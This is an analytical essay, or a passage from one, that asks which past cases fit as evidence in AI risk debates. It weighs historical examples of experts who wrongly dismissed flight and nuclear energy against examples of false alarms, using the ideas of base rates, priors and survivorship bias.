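# Dismissed technologies, false alarms and the choice of reference class for AI risk

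## Two arguments from history and the terms needed to test them

People who disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to the history of technology, and they draw opposite lessons from it. Their dispute mostly concerns superhuman AI, meaning software that would outperform people at nearly all mental work, and the chance that such software would slip out of human control and do harm on the scale of a world war or worse. Some point to scientists who declared a technology impossible shortly before somebody built it. Others point to warnings about new technologies that came to nothing. Stripped down, the two arguments look much alike:

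- The argument from failed dismissals: experts called nuclear energy impossible, and they were wrong. So the experts who call superhuman AI impossible may be wrong as well.
- The argument from false alarms: people feared earlier technologies, and they were wrong. So the people who fear AI are probably wrong as well.

In his talk slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists reasons people give for ignoring the risk. He answers "It'll never happen" with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed atomic power as moonshine, and the next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The writer Arthur C. Clarke stated the same idea as a rule, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible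 "is very probably wrong". The blogger Scott Alexander half-jokingly applied this rule to a book of Russell's in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020).

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, summed up the opposing case: "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." Russell quotes this in order to attack it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) reviews a century of predicted catastrophes, from poison gas to nuclear war to terrorism, and treats AI as the latest example. Rikki Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, presents history as a record of technology making lives better.

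The conclusions differ in strength. A single failed dismissal is enough to support "may be wrong", because it shows that experts can fail. "Probably wrong" is a claim about frequency, so it requires counting cases. Alexander noted on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had enjoyed Russell's story but scorned a version of the other argument based on old fears about coffee.

### Whether it can exist and whether it will do harm

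The arguments also answer different questions. Rutherford's remark concerned the feasibility question, which is whether and when a technology will exist. Fears about coffee concerned the danger question, which is whether a technology will do grave harm once it exists. A *dismissal* is a statement by someone with relevant standing that a technology cannot be built or is very far off. Russell's 2019 article contains an example of each kind. A report for the AI100 project, a long-running study of AI, described superhuman robots as probably not even possible, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An *alarm* is a warning that a technology will cause serious harm. On each question, experts can answer yes or no and be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

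The feasibility question:

| | The technology arrived | The technology has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | Heavier-than-air flight | Perpetual motion machines |
| Experts expected it | Nuclear energy | Flying cars as everyday transport |

The danger question:

| | Grave harm came | Grave harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raised an alarm | Lead in petrol | The first atomic bomb test setting fire to the atmosphere |
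| Hardly anyone did | The drug thalidomide | The zip fastener |

Filling in such tables requires judgment calls. Nuclear energy could go in either row of the feasibility table, because Rutherford dismissed it while the chemist Frederick Soddy, as UnHerd recounts, correctly expected it. Astral Codex Ten counts lead in petrol among the things people worried about too little, yet some doctors warned against it in the 1920s. Lead in petrol belongs in the top row only if warnings from a few dissenting doctors count as an alarm.

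The harmless cell needs the most care, because a *false alarm*, strictly, is an alarm whose harm would not have come even if nobody had acted. The fear that the bomb test would set the atmosphere on fire meets this definition. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, the physicist Hans Bethe had calculated beforehand that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, and no precaution was needed to prevent it. Mueller's Cold War examples are less clear. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war, and no such war has come. But Mueller himself cites with approval a newspaper editorial on how societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If warnings helped produce restraint, and restraint kept the peace, then Morgenthau was wrong that war was inevitable, but the general alarm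 was true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that some awful things never happened because somebody made people discuss them in time.

### The vocabulary of forecasting from past cases

The examples in the argument from failed dismissals come from the top left cell of the feasibility table, and those in the argument from false alarms come from the top right cell of the danger table. Judging how strongly these examples support each argument requires a few terms from the study of forecasting.

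A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case and uses to predict its outcome. A family guessing how long its new kitchen will take might look at the last ten kitchens the same builder fitted. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that had the outcome being forecast. If four of those ten kitchens ran more than a month late, the base rate for a long delay is 40 percent.

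Someone who forecasts from the details of the case itself takes the *inside view*, and someone who forecasts from the record of similar cases takes the *outside view*. An example on the discussion site LessWrong is a worker who has thirty days to finish a job. The worker predicts five days on the inside view, because a fifth of the job should get done each day, and thirty days on the outside view, because every earlier job ended just before its deadline.

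A *prior* is the probability someone holds before counting a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability after counting it. If a walker puts the chance of rain at 20 percent on waking and at 60 percent after seeing dark clouds, the prior is 20 percent and the posterior is 60 percent. *Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that reached us because of how they turned out. For example, old chairs in antique shops seem sturdier than new ones partly because the flimsy old chairs were thrown away.

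These terms turn the slogans into claims that can be checked. Clarke's rule is a claim about a base rate, namely that most entries in the top row of the feasibility table belong on the left. If Etzioni is right that people have been scared at the rise of every technology, then they feared the harmful ones and the harmless ones alike, so their fear cannot help anyone tell the two apart. Learning that people fear AI should therefore leave the posterior equal to the prior. That is a reason to ignore the fear as evidence, but not a reason to think AI is safe. Concluding that would require the base rate of grave harm among technologies in general, which Etzioni's sentence does not contain.

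### Kahneman and Lovallo's case for the outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) did much to make forecasters take past cases seriously. In it, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. This makes managers too timid about single gambles, because they forget that gains and losses even out over many gambles, and too bold in their forecasts, because they start from a plan and imagine it going roughly as written.

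Their main illustration came from Kahneman's own work. In 1976 he was leading a team that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli education ministry. After about a year he asked the members to privately write down how long a complete draft would take. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to think of other teams that had started from scratch and picture them at the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. When asked how the present team compared, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest.

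Fox already knew how other teams had fared, yet his own private estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman attributes the gap between estimate and outcome to what a plan leaves out. The chapters the team had already written were the easy ones, and nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay the rest. Each was unlikely, but many unlikely things can go wrong in a long project, and the record of other teams already includes their effects.

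Kahneman recommends starting with a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the category a case belongs to, and then adjusting it for the particulars. If all we know about a woman is that she lives in New York, our best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If we then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, a higher guess is reasonable. For the curriculum, Fox's answers provided the baseline, and his rating of "below average" justified a small adjustment for the worse.

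Studies of everyday deadlines support the same conclusion. Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, describes research by Roger Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar past tasks, the students said they had finished them one day before the deadline, so they knew the right base rate but had not used it in their prediction.

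Kahneman and Lovallo's general claim is that if people apply both methods with equal intelligence and skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield ...". Kahneman later called the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and admitted that an informal survey of one man's memory fell short of scientific standards. He made the case for the outside view depend on a proper choice of reference class.

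Choosing a reference class was easy in the curriculum story. Fox knew of quite a few teams that had attempted the same task, several of them in detail, and he could compare them at the same point, about a year in. The outcome was either a completion date or an abandoned project, which left little to argue about. He also remembered the teams that gave up. Someone who looked only at finished textbooks in a library would have found a failure rate of zero because of survivorship bias.

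Large construction projects offer similar conditions, and planners already use the method there. Collins, in *The outside view*, notes its use for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway. In the simplest version, Collins explains, the planner just uses the average overrun of comparable projects as the forecast. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use the method for non-routine projects, alongside their traditional ones; even a non-routine tramway can be compared with other tramways.

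Superhuman AI has no comparable cases of that kind. Flight, nuclear energy and perpetual motion have little in common except that somebody doubted them, and nobody can say what would count as the same stage of development in each. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects reference classes for AI catastrophe, but grants that such a technology is "in a real sense unprecedented" and proposes the classes as the start of a conversation. That use is reasonable, but much weaker than Kahneman's use of Fox's estimate of seven to ten years. Anyone who cites the 1993 paper to support an argument about AI is drawing confidence from a setting where cases repeat.

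### Why a good record on one question does not settle the other

For harm that only a finished technology could cause, the two questions join in a simple product:

P(grave harm) = P(it is built) × P(grave harm, if it is built)

The argument from failed dismissals acts on the first factor, the probability that superhuman AI will ever exist. Someone who puts that probability at 50 percent, and the chance of grave harm if it does exist at 10 percent, faces an overall risk estimate of 5 percent. If the argument convinces them that superhuman AI is certain to arrive, their estimate rises to 10 percent at most, because the Rutherford story has no bearing on how likely such an AI is to do harm. Russell conceded this in a 2014 reply to sceptics, which LessWrong reproduced. He told the story of Rutherford and Szilard and added that none of it proves AI will be the end of the world.

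The inference does work in the other direction. A sound dismissal also settles the question of danger, because a technology that cannot exist cannot hurt anyone. *Don't Worry*, a blog post on old claims that a nuclear chain reaction could not happen, compares them with the assurance that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or do nefarious tasks well. Such reassurance is a claim about feasibility, and it holds only while AI remains incapable of these things. A record of false alarms has no bearing on feasibility, the first factor. Coffee, for example, was already on sale when people quarrelled over its dangers.

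Much of the public argument uses experts' track records on one factor to support claims about the other. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) asks readers to choose between two groups of experts, one that he says sounds reasonable but has been wrong for a decade, and one that says wild things and keeps being right. The errors he attributes to the first group concern capability, such as an analyst's repeated forecast that AI would get no better. But he wants readers to adopt the second group's belief that the world is heading for catastrophe.

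The record supports that belief only if whatever made these people right about what the technology would be able to do also makes them more likely to be right about the harm it will cause. That may be true. Someone who forecasts AI well because they understand how it works might, for the same reason, see how it could go wrong. But a person can also forecast capability well by extending a trend and correcting the forecast every few months, and nobody has had that kind of practice with catastrophes. How safe a powerful system turns out to be also depends on what governments and companies do, which is a different subject from what the technology can do.

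How strongly a good forecasting record supports a group's warnings depends on how much likelier that record would be if the warnings were true than if they were false. Suppose a reader starts by giving the warnings a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If a good record is twice as likely when the warnings are true, the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability rises to about 18 percent. If the record is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10 percent, however long the run of successes. Likewise, a sceptic who rightly called some past panic foolish deserves extra trust about AI only to the degree that the same judgment is at work in both cases.

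## Checking the best-known stories of experts proved wrong

The argument from failed dismissals relies on a few stories, mostly about flight and nuclear energy, and people who retell them tend to exaggerate. They turn "not by this method" into "never", and a gloomy remark to a brother into a forecast. Judging by the original words, the astronomer Simon Newcomb's dismissal of flying machines was about as bad as its reputation, but Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was much more reasonable than Russell's version suggests.

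### Flight

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville "that man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers were flying by 1903, and Wilbur said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. The evidence for the remark is therefore his memory of it seven years later, in a speech where he told it as a joke at his own expense.

The circumstances make Wilbur's remark believable. The glider the brothers tested near Kitty Hawk in the summer of 1901 gave about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and they went home discouraged. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured some two hundred wing shapes and got figures they could trust. Their powered machine first flew on 17 December 1903. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, gives Wilbur's figure as a thousand years instead of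 fifty. Either way, Wilbur was speaking after a bad season, and he was back at work within weeks. But he probably knew as much about flying as anyone alive, and he thought success was far off.

Newcomb, the most eminent American astronomer of his day, wrote in "Is the Airship Coming?" (McClure's Magazine, September 1901) that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place at will required "some new metal or some new force". He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives its wings four times the area but makes the whole eight times as heavy, so a design that works at the size of a bird fails at the size of a man. In "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", published in The Independent on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, he asked whether flight might belong among the "problems with which man can never cope" and wondered how a pilot could ever stop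 without falling.

Newcomb did hedge. His most quoted sentence rules out only a practical long-distance machine made from known substances, machinery and forces, and people who mock him often leave out that qualification. He was still wrong, because the Wrights' aircraft consisted of spruce, muslin, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were already known. He had the evidence he needed but reasoned badly from it. He doubted that a flying machine could stop safely, yet the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides before his death in 1896 and had landed from nearly all of them. Newcomb's scale argument is sound for enlarging a fixed design, but an aircraft did not have to be an enlarged bird.

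Nobody has found a source for the 1895 declaration that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", which is attributed to Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the late nineteenth century. In December 1896 he did write a note declining to join the Aeronautical Society, in which he professed "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In an interview that the Newark Advocate printed in 1902, he doubted balloons as well and said no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. He was wrong, but the 1896 note contains no calculation and no claim of impossibility.

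### Rutherford, Szilard and the moonshine speech

Reports of Rutherford's words differed from the start. The Times of 12 September 1933, reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction, reported that he called the bombardment of atoms with protons "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". It also reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version that limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". Two other reports had no such limit. In Nature's report, he called the hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine". Two days after the speech, a cable printed in New Zealand, Rutherford's home country, as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) said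 experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

Rutherford's remark makes sense because his speech was about an experiment done in his own laboratory at Cambridge. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium there and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton had carried, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used a hundred million million electron volts for every 17 million released, or about six million times as much. Rutherford was right about this method, which Backreaction compares to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

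In an Associated Press story from the same week, which Badash and colleagues found, three American scientists agreed with him and two did not. One of the dissenters, Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Atomic power did come, as Lawrence expected, but better aim had nothing to do with it. Badash and colleagues conclude that all the optimists of the period hoped to improve known processes, and that nobody foresaw a nucleus breaking into two large pieces.

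According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?* (2011) that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release atomic energy. Jenkin reads his public scepticism as "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. If so, the speech is not evidence of what experts believed.

Some facts fit the idea that Rutherford was hiding the prospect of a bomb. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot decide whether the second remark was more than idle chatter. But in a public lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities",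 if only someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. He would hardly have pointed an audience towards the right particle if he had been hiding this prospect. The simpler reading is that he meant what the longer versions of the quotation say, and that he grew more hopeful as the evidence changed.

Accounts of Szilard's half of the story also differ. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him as fresh from Rutherford's lecture, but the lecture took place in Leicester, some ninety miles from the London street corner where the idea came to him. In *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of taped interviews, Szilard says he read about the speech in the newspapers, thought about it as he walked around London, and had the idea as he crossed Southampton Row. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb,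 dates the moment to 12 September. But according to BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard also told a version in which he fretted for weeks in his hotel room and found the answer in early October.

The idea got around Rutherford's arithmetic because the reaction would supply its own projectiles, so experimenters would not have to spend energy on each hit. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an element gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, then in a large enough lump one neutron leads to two, then four, then eight, and after eighty rounds to more than 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

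Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and in the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the principle of the chain reaction. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps in Russia. Szilard also proposed a different scheme to Rutherford, a hopeless one using charged particles, and Rutherford threw him out of his office. In the last days of 1938, after experiments in America had ruled out indium as well, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first sign of fission. A month later Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter.

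In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell writes that the release of nuclear energy went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours", and warns against betting on the failure of human ingenuity. The warning is fair, but the twenty-four-hour figure is misleading even if the September date is correct. In 1933 Szilard had a correct principle but knew of no material that would sustain a chain reaction, and he later gave up on the idea for a time. Physicists discovered fission five years after Rutherford's speech, and the first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after it.

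The same archive contains better examples. Niels Bohr, whose theory of the atom had won him the Nobel Prize, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He was speaking of usable energy in general, not one machine, and fission was discovered less than three years later. Robert Oppenheimer dismissed something that had already happened. When he heard early in 1939 that uranium nuclei split, he promptly "proved" that they could not, but he changed his mind within hours, after seeing the pulses on an oscilloscope.

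Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, is a closer precedent than Rutherford for misplaced reassurance about *harm*. He objected to people who kept alive the fear of an atomic catastrophe, and he was convinced that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage". Citing real measurements, he pointed out that most elements are already in their most stable state and that those that would release energy by breaking up make up less than one percent of matter. Badash and colleagues note that he missed fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and the fact that one percent of the Earth's crust is a great deal of material.

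### Fermi's ten percent

Enrico Fermi led the team that built the Chicago reactor, so his early doubts are a favourite example. The evidence for them is Szilard's recollection. Early in February 1939 Szilard, worried about Germany, asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that any work on neutrons from uranium should stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and the two went to ask him what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

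Later versions change what Fermi was dismissing. In the retelling in *If Anyone Builds It*, Rabi asks Fermi whether chain reactions are "the real deal", and Fermi replies "Nuts!" In Szilard's account, and in that of Badash and colleagues, Fermi was rejecting a proposal for secrecy, which went against his views on open science. Yudkowsky, in a 2017 essay, writes that Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is right, since Fermi gave the idea a 10 percent chance, but the wording makes it sound as if he had ruled it out. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had raised it at a conference in Washington days before.

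The ten percent estimate wasn't foolish in early February either. Nobody had yet detected neutrons from fission, and detecting them would not have proved that a chain reaction was possible, since many escape or get absorbed without causing another fission. Fermi later recalled that a slightly larger or smaller number of neutrons might have determined whether a reaction was possible. Within weeks he and Szilard had detected the neutrons in separate experiments, and by mid-March he was ready to brief the US Navy. Some later errors were too optimistic. That spring Fermi's group, including Szilard, was inclined to think that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a reaction, until the visiting physicist George Placzek showed them why they were wrong.

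The Fermi story is mostly about a careful man who made a low estimate and revised it in about a month. It also shows that judging how likely something is differs from deciding what to do about it. Even where they agreed on the physics, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions.

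### Quotations nobody can trace

Lists of failed predictions mix these episodes with quotations that have no source. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. IBM traces the story to a stockholders' meeting in 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr, reported that a sales trip for one new machine had brought in eighteen orders when the company had expected five.

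Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, supposedly announced in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. The researcher Eber Jeffery searched for the remark in 1940 and found no trace of it. The line does appear as a joke in the 1899 almanack of the humour magazine Punch. Bill Gates denies ever saying that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and nobody has produced a record of it.

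The invented quotations are short and absolute, and they mention no method, date or reason. Genuine dismissals usually come with conditions, as Rutherford's and Newcomb's did. A reader who learns about expert error from lists that include the invented quotations will think that experts are more reckless than they are.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, used the flight and nuclear stories in a larger argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do almost any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Yudkowsky was responding to people who thought AGI was so far off that safety work could wait for a clearer sign.

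He begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. A student alone reported it 75 percent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored it only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that the smoke was evidence enough, and that people held back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes acceptable to leave. His claim is that AGI will produce smoke and never an alarm. The argument then goes roughly like this:

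1. A distant danger can still call for work now. Russell's comparison is a message that aliens will land in thirty years, which nobody would file away for later.
2. Breakthroughs often look decades off until a few years before they come, even to the people who make them. Wright and Fermi are the evidence.
3. The date depends on what the best-informed group knows. Everyone else judges by their own knowledge and sees a bigger gap than the leaders do.
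4. Experts judge difficulty by today's tools, and tomorrow's will be better. Yudkowsky reads Rutherford's moonshine remark as a complaint of this kind.
5. Confident statements that AGI is far off do not come from any worked-out model. When Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody would manage within two years, he got a silence and then two tentative answers.

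Yudkowsky infers that no sign short of a working AGI will convince everybody, so anyone waiting for one will wait until it is too late. People also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years off. His point is that the speaker's state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do this", was the same then as when flight was two years off.

### Which stories bear the weight

The gap in the last column below runs to the Wrights' flight of December 1903 or the Chicago reactor of December 1942.

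| Who and when | What he said | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, December 1896 | No faith in flight except by balloon | 7 years |
| Wilbur Wright, summer 1901 | Not for fifty years | 2 years 4 months |
| Newcomb, October 1903 | Perhaps never | 8 weeks |
| Rutherford, September 1933 | Not by bombarding atoms with present means | 9 years |
| Bohr, January 1936 | Ever more remote | 7 years |
| Szilard, December 1938 | Withdrew his own patent | 4 years |
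| Fermi, February 1939 | One chance in ten | 4 years |

Wright and Szilard support step 2 best, because each was at the front of his field and was discouraged shortly before the decisive advance. Newcomb supports step 3, because he was an outsider to aviation and published his doubts while the Wrights were already in camp at Kitty Hawk. Rutherford does not support step 4. His objection was to an energy balance, and a phenomenon nobody had yet seen overturned it. Better accelerators would not have done so in time to matter. Fermi's number supports the argument only weakly. Yudkowsky admits he had lost the source for a second Fermi remark, from 1940, that nuclear power was fifty years off.

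One reader replied to the essay with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, a breakthrough with a steady 2 percent chance of arriving each year is always fifty years off on average, so an expert who says "fifty years" two years before it arrives has made no mistake. But the same expert should also grant about a 4 percent chance of success within two years. The reply defends experts who give averages, but not Newcomb, who offered something close to a proof.

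Another reader, who worked on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, accepted that a secret project might be in the lead but thought it improbable. This is a fair objection to step 3, because seeing no sign of a leading project is weak evidence that there is none, and the evidence grows stronger the more people and money such a project would need.

The most serious difficulty for the essay is that the discovery of fission did set off something like an alarm in 1939, six years before Hiroshima. On the night of 25 January the Columbia physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Newspapers had the story within days. After a French team reported in April that each fission released several neutrons, officials in Berlin met to secure the country's uranium, and a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to buy up Belgium's.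 Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable.

Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this was smoke. Bohr reasoned that April that a bomb was out of reach because it would take "the entire efforts of a country", and the United States later built one with an effort on roughly that scale. Britain's research had nearly lapsed by the spring of 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of the right isotope would be enough. The record therefore gives more support to Yudkowsky's narrow claim, that experts will go on disputing the signs, than to the idea that nobody can act on them. Several governments acted on disputed signs within days. They had a published measurement that specialists could repeat, and we can't tell from the nuclear case whether AI offers anything as definite.

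Newcomb's case shows that a leading scientist can publish an argued and nearly unconditional dismissal of powered flight two months before it happens. Wright's shows that the person about to succeed can think success is decades away when it is a little over two years away. So an expert's "impossible" doesn't settle the matter, and an expert's discouragement doesn't prove that there is plenty of time. We can't use these cases to estimate how often experts are wrong in these ways, because people seldom retell the dismissals that held up.

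## How selection changes what the stories prove

The astronomer Simon Newcomb's 1901 doubts about flying machines are famous because flying machines work. People remember a dismissal mostly when the technology later succeeded, and those who argue from failed dismissals then choose the remembered cases that support their point.

### What a list of ten examples is worth

Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 technologies. If each dismissal had a 2 percent chance of being wrong, we would expect about 20 wrong dismissals, compared with about 500 if the chance was 50 percent.

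Now someone searches the 1,000 dismissals for ten wrong ones to put in a book. If half of all dismissals are wrong, the search is almost certain to succeed. If only 2 percent are, it still succeeds about 99.5 percent of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities, about 1.005 to 1, determines how much the finding should change anyone's view. A reader who gave the 50 percent hypothesis a one-in-ten chance before reading the book should still give it about one in ten afterward.

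Suppose instead that someone writes all 1,000 dismissals on slips of paper, draws one at random, and finds that it was wrong. That had a 50 percent chance on one hypothesis and a 2 percent chance on the other, so it favours the first by 25 to 1. The same reader should raise their probability for the first hypothesis from 10 percent to about 74 percent. Ten wrong dismissals in a row would favour it by about 95 trillion to 1, even if they were the same ten stories that went into the book. The random draws are stronger evidence because, if experts were nearly always right, the searcher would still have found ten wrong dismissals, but the person drawing slips would probably have drawn ten correct ones.

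Someone collecting wrong dismissals can correct for much of the selection by reporting how many dismissals they examined, which the usual lists of failed predictions don't do. Ten wrong dismissals among the first twenty examined strongly support the 50 percent hypothesis, and ten among the first five hundred support the 2 percent hypothesis just as clearly.

The hat example also assumes that all 1,000 slips survived. Suppose people still retell half of the wrong dismissals but only one in a hundred of the right ones. If 2 percent were wrong, people retell 10 of the 20 wrong ones and about 10 of the 980 right ones, so about half of the stories show experts failing. If 50 percent were wrong, about 98 percent of the stories show experts failing. Even an honest person who picks one of these stories at random learns little from it.

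| What the reader learns | Chance if 2% were wrong | Chance if 50% were wrong | Support for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of all 1,000 turned up ten wrong dismissals | 99.5% | almost 100% | 1.005 to 1 |
| One story drawn from those people still retell was wrong | 51% | 98% | 1.9 to 1 |
| One dismissal drawn from all 1,000 was wrong | 2% | 50% | 25 to 1 |

The retelling rates in the example are made up, but the same calculation works for any rates. Among remembered dismissals, the odds that a dismissal was wrong equal the odds among all dismissals multiplied by how many times likelier people are to retell a wrong one than a right one. In the example, people were 50 times likelier to retell a wrong one, which turned odds of 2 to 98 into roughly even odds.

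### Why failures are hard to find

There is some evidence that the record is lopsided. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) complain that historians of technology prefer successes. They cite a 1983 paper by the historian John Staudenmaier, according to which only 9 articles in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture* studied failed innovations. They introduce the figure cautiously, with "it has been claimed", but Staudenmaier knew the journal well, since he analysed nearly 300 of its articles for his book *Technology's Storytellers* (paperback 1989).

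Failure is too common for nine articles in 25 volumes to be a fair share. In *Von Wasserwerfern und Mikrowellen* ("On Water Cannon and Microwaves"), the historian of technology Reinhold Bauer (2006) cites research from the 1960s on large firms with strong development departments, which spent about 85 percent of their development time on products that never succeeded on the market. A researcher quoted in CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research organisation, says that seven to nine in ten industrial innovations are expected to fail. The neglect has eased since Staudenmaier's count. According to Bauer's *Failed innovations* (2013), an article called for studies of failure as early as 1959, and a few scholars began to write them in the late 1980s.

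Bauer describes a failure of the kind that histories of technology usually leave out. In November 1977 the Hansa colliery in Dortmund began cutting coal with jets of water. Newspapers announced the rescue of the region's mining industry, and Bauer finds that nobody had doubted the method when the company chose it in 1973. But one of the two large trials had taken place in easy ground, and engineers had calculated the output of the other from short tests. Hansa's coal was tough and rubbery, and the jets performed far below plan. A gas explosion killed eight miners in March 1979, and the company gave up the following year. The experts at Hansa were as wrong as Newcomb, but they expected too much of a technology rather than too little, and their mistake is rarely retold.

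Histories of successful technologies can also leave out their early difficulties. Pinch and Bijker write that histories of plastics tend to begin with the excellent properties of Bakelite, whose inventor published the process in 1909. But chemists hardly noticed it for about ten years, and its prospects grew worse during the First World War. In 1918 the dumping of leftover war stocks of phenol, its raw material, made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. A chemist who dismissed Bakelite in 1917 would look foolish in a modern list of bad predictions, though prices that year gave good grounds for doubt.

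Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, modelled the general effect in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). People learn about management from the companies they can see, which are the survivors. Denrell showed that a risky practice with no relation to performance across all companies can still seem to improve it among the survivors. For example, if 100 cautious firms each earn 5 million a year, and half of 100 bold firms earn 15 million while the other half lose 5 million, both groups average 5 million. Once the loss-making firms close, an observer sees cautious firms earning 5 million and bold ones earning 15 million, and wrongly concludes that boldness raises profits.

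Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports where the idea came from. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell realized that a person needs the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". The Wright brothers carried on after a discouraging season, but so did the many people who spent their savings on perpetual motion machines. Someone who studies only successful inventors will find many who stubbornly ignored expert doubt, and may take that stubbornness for a sign of being right.

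Denrell's subject is companies, which can disappear through bankruptcy. A dismissed technology can also disappear, and then nobody has a reason to quote the dismissal. Denrell's model and Staudenmaier's count make it likely that people retell wrong dismissals more often than right ones, but neither shows how much more often. The example above set this retelling factor at 50.

### Dismissals that held up

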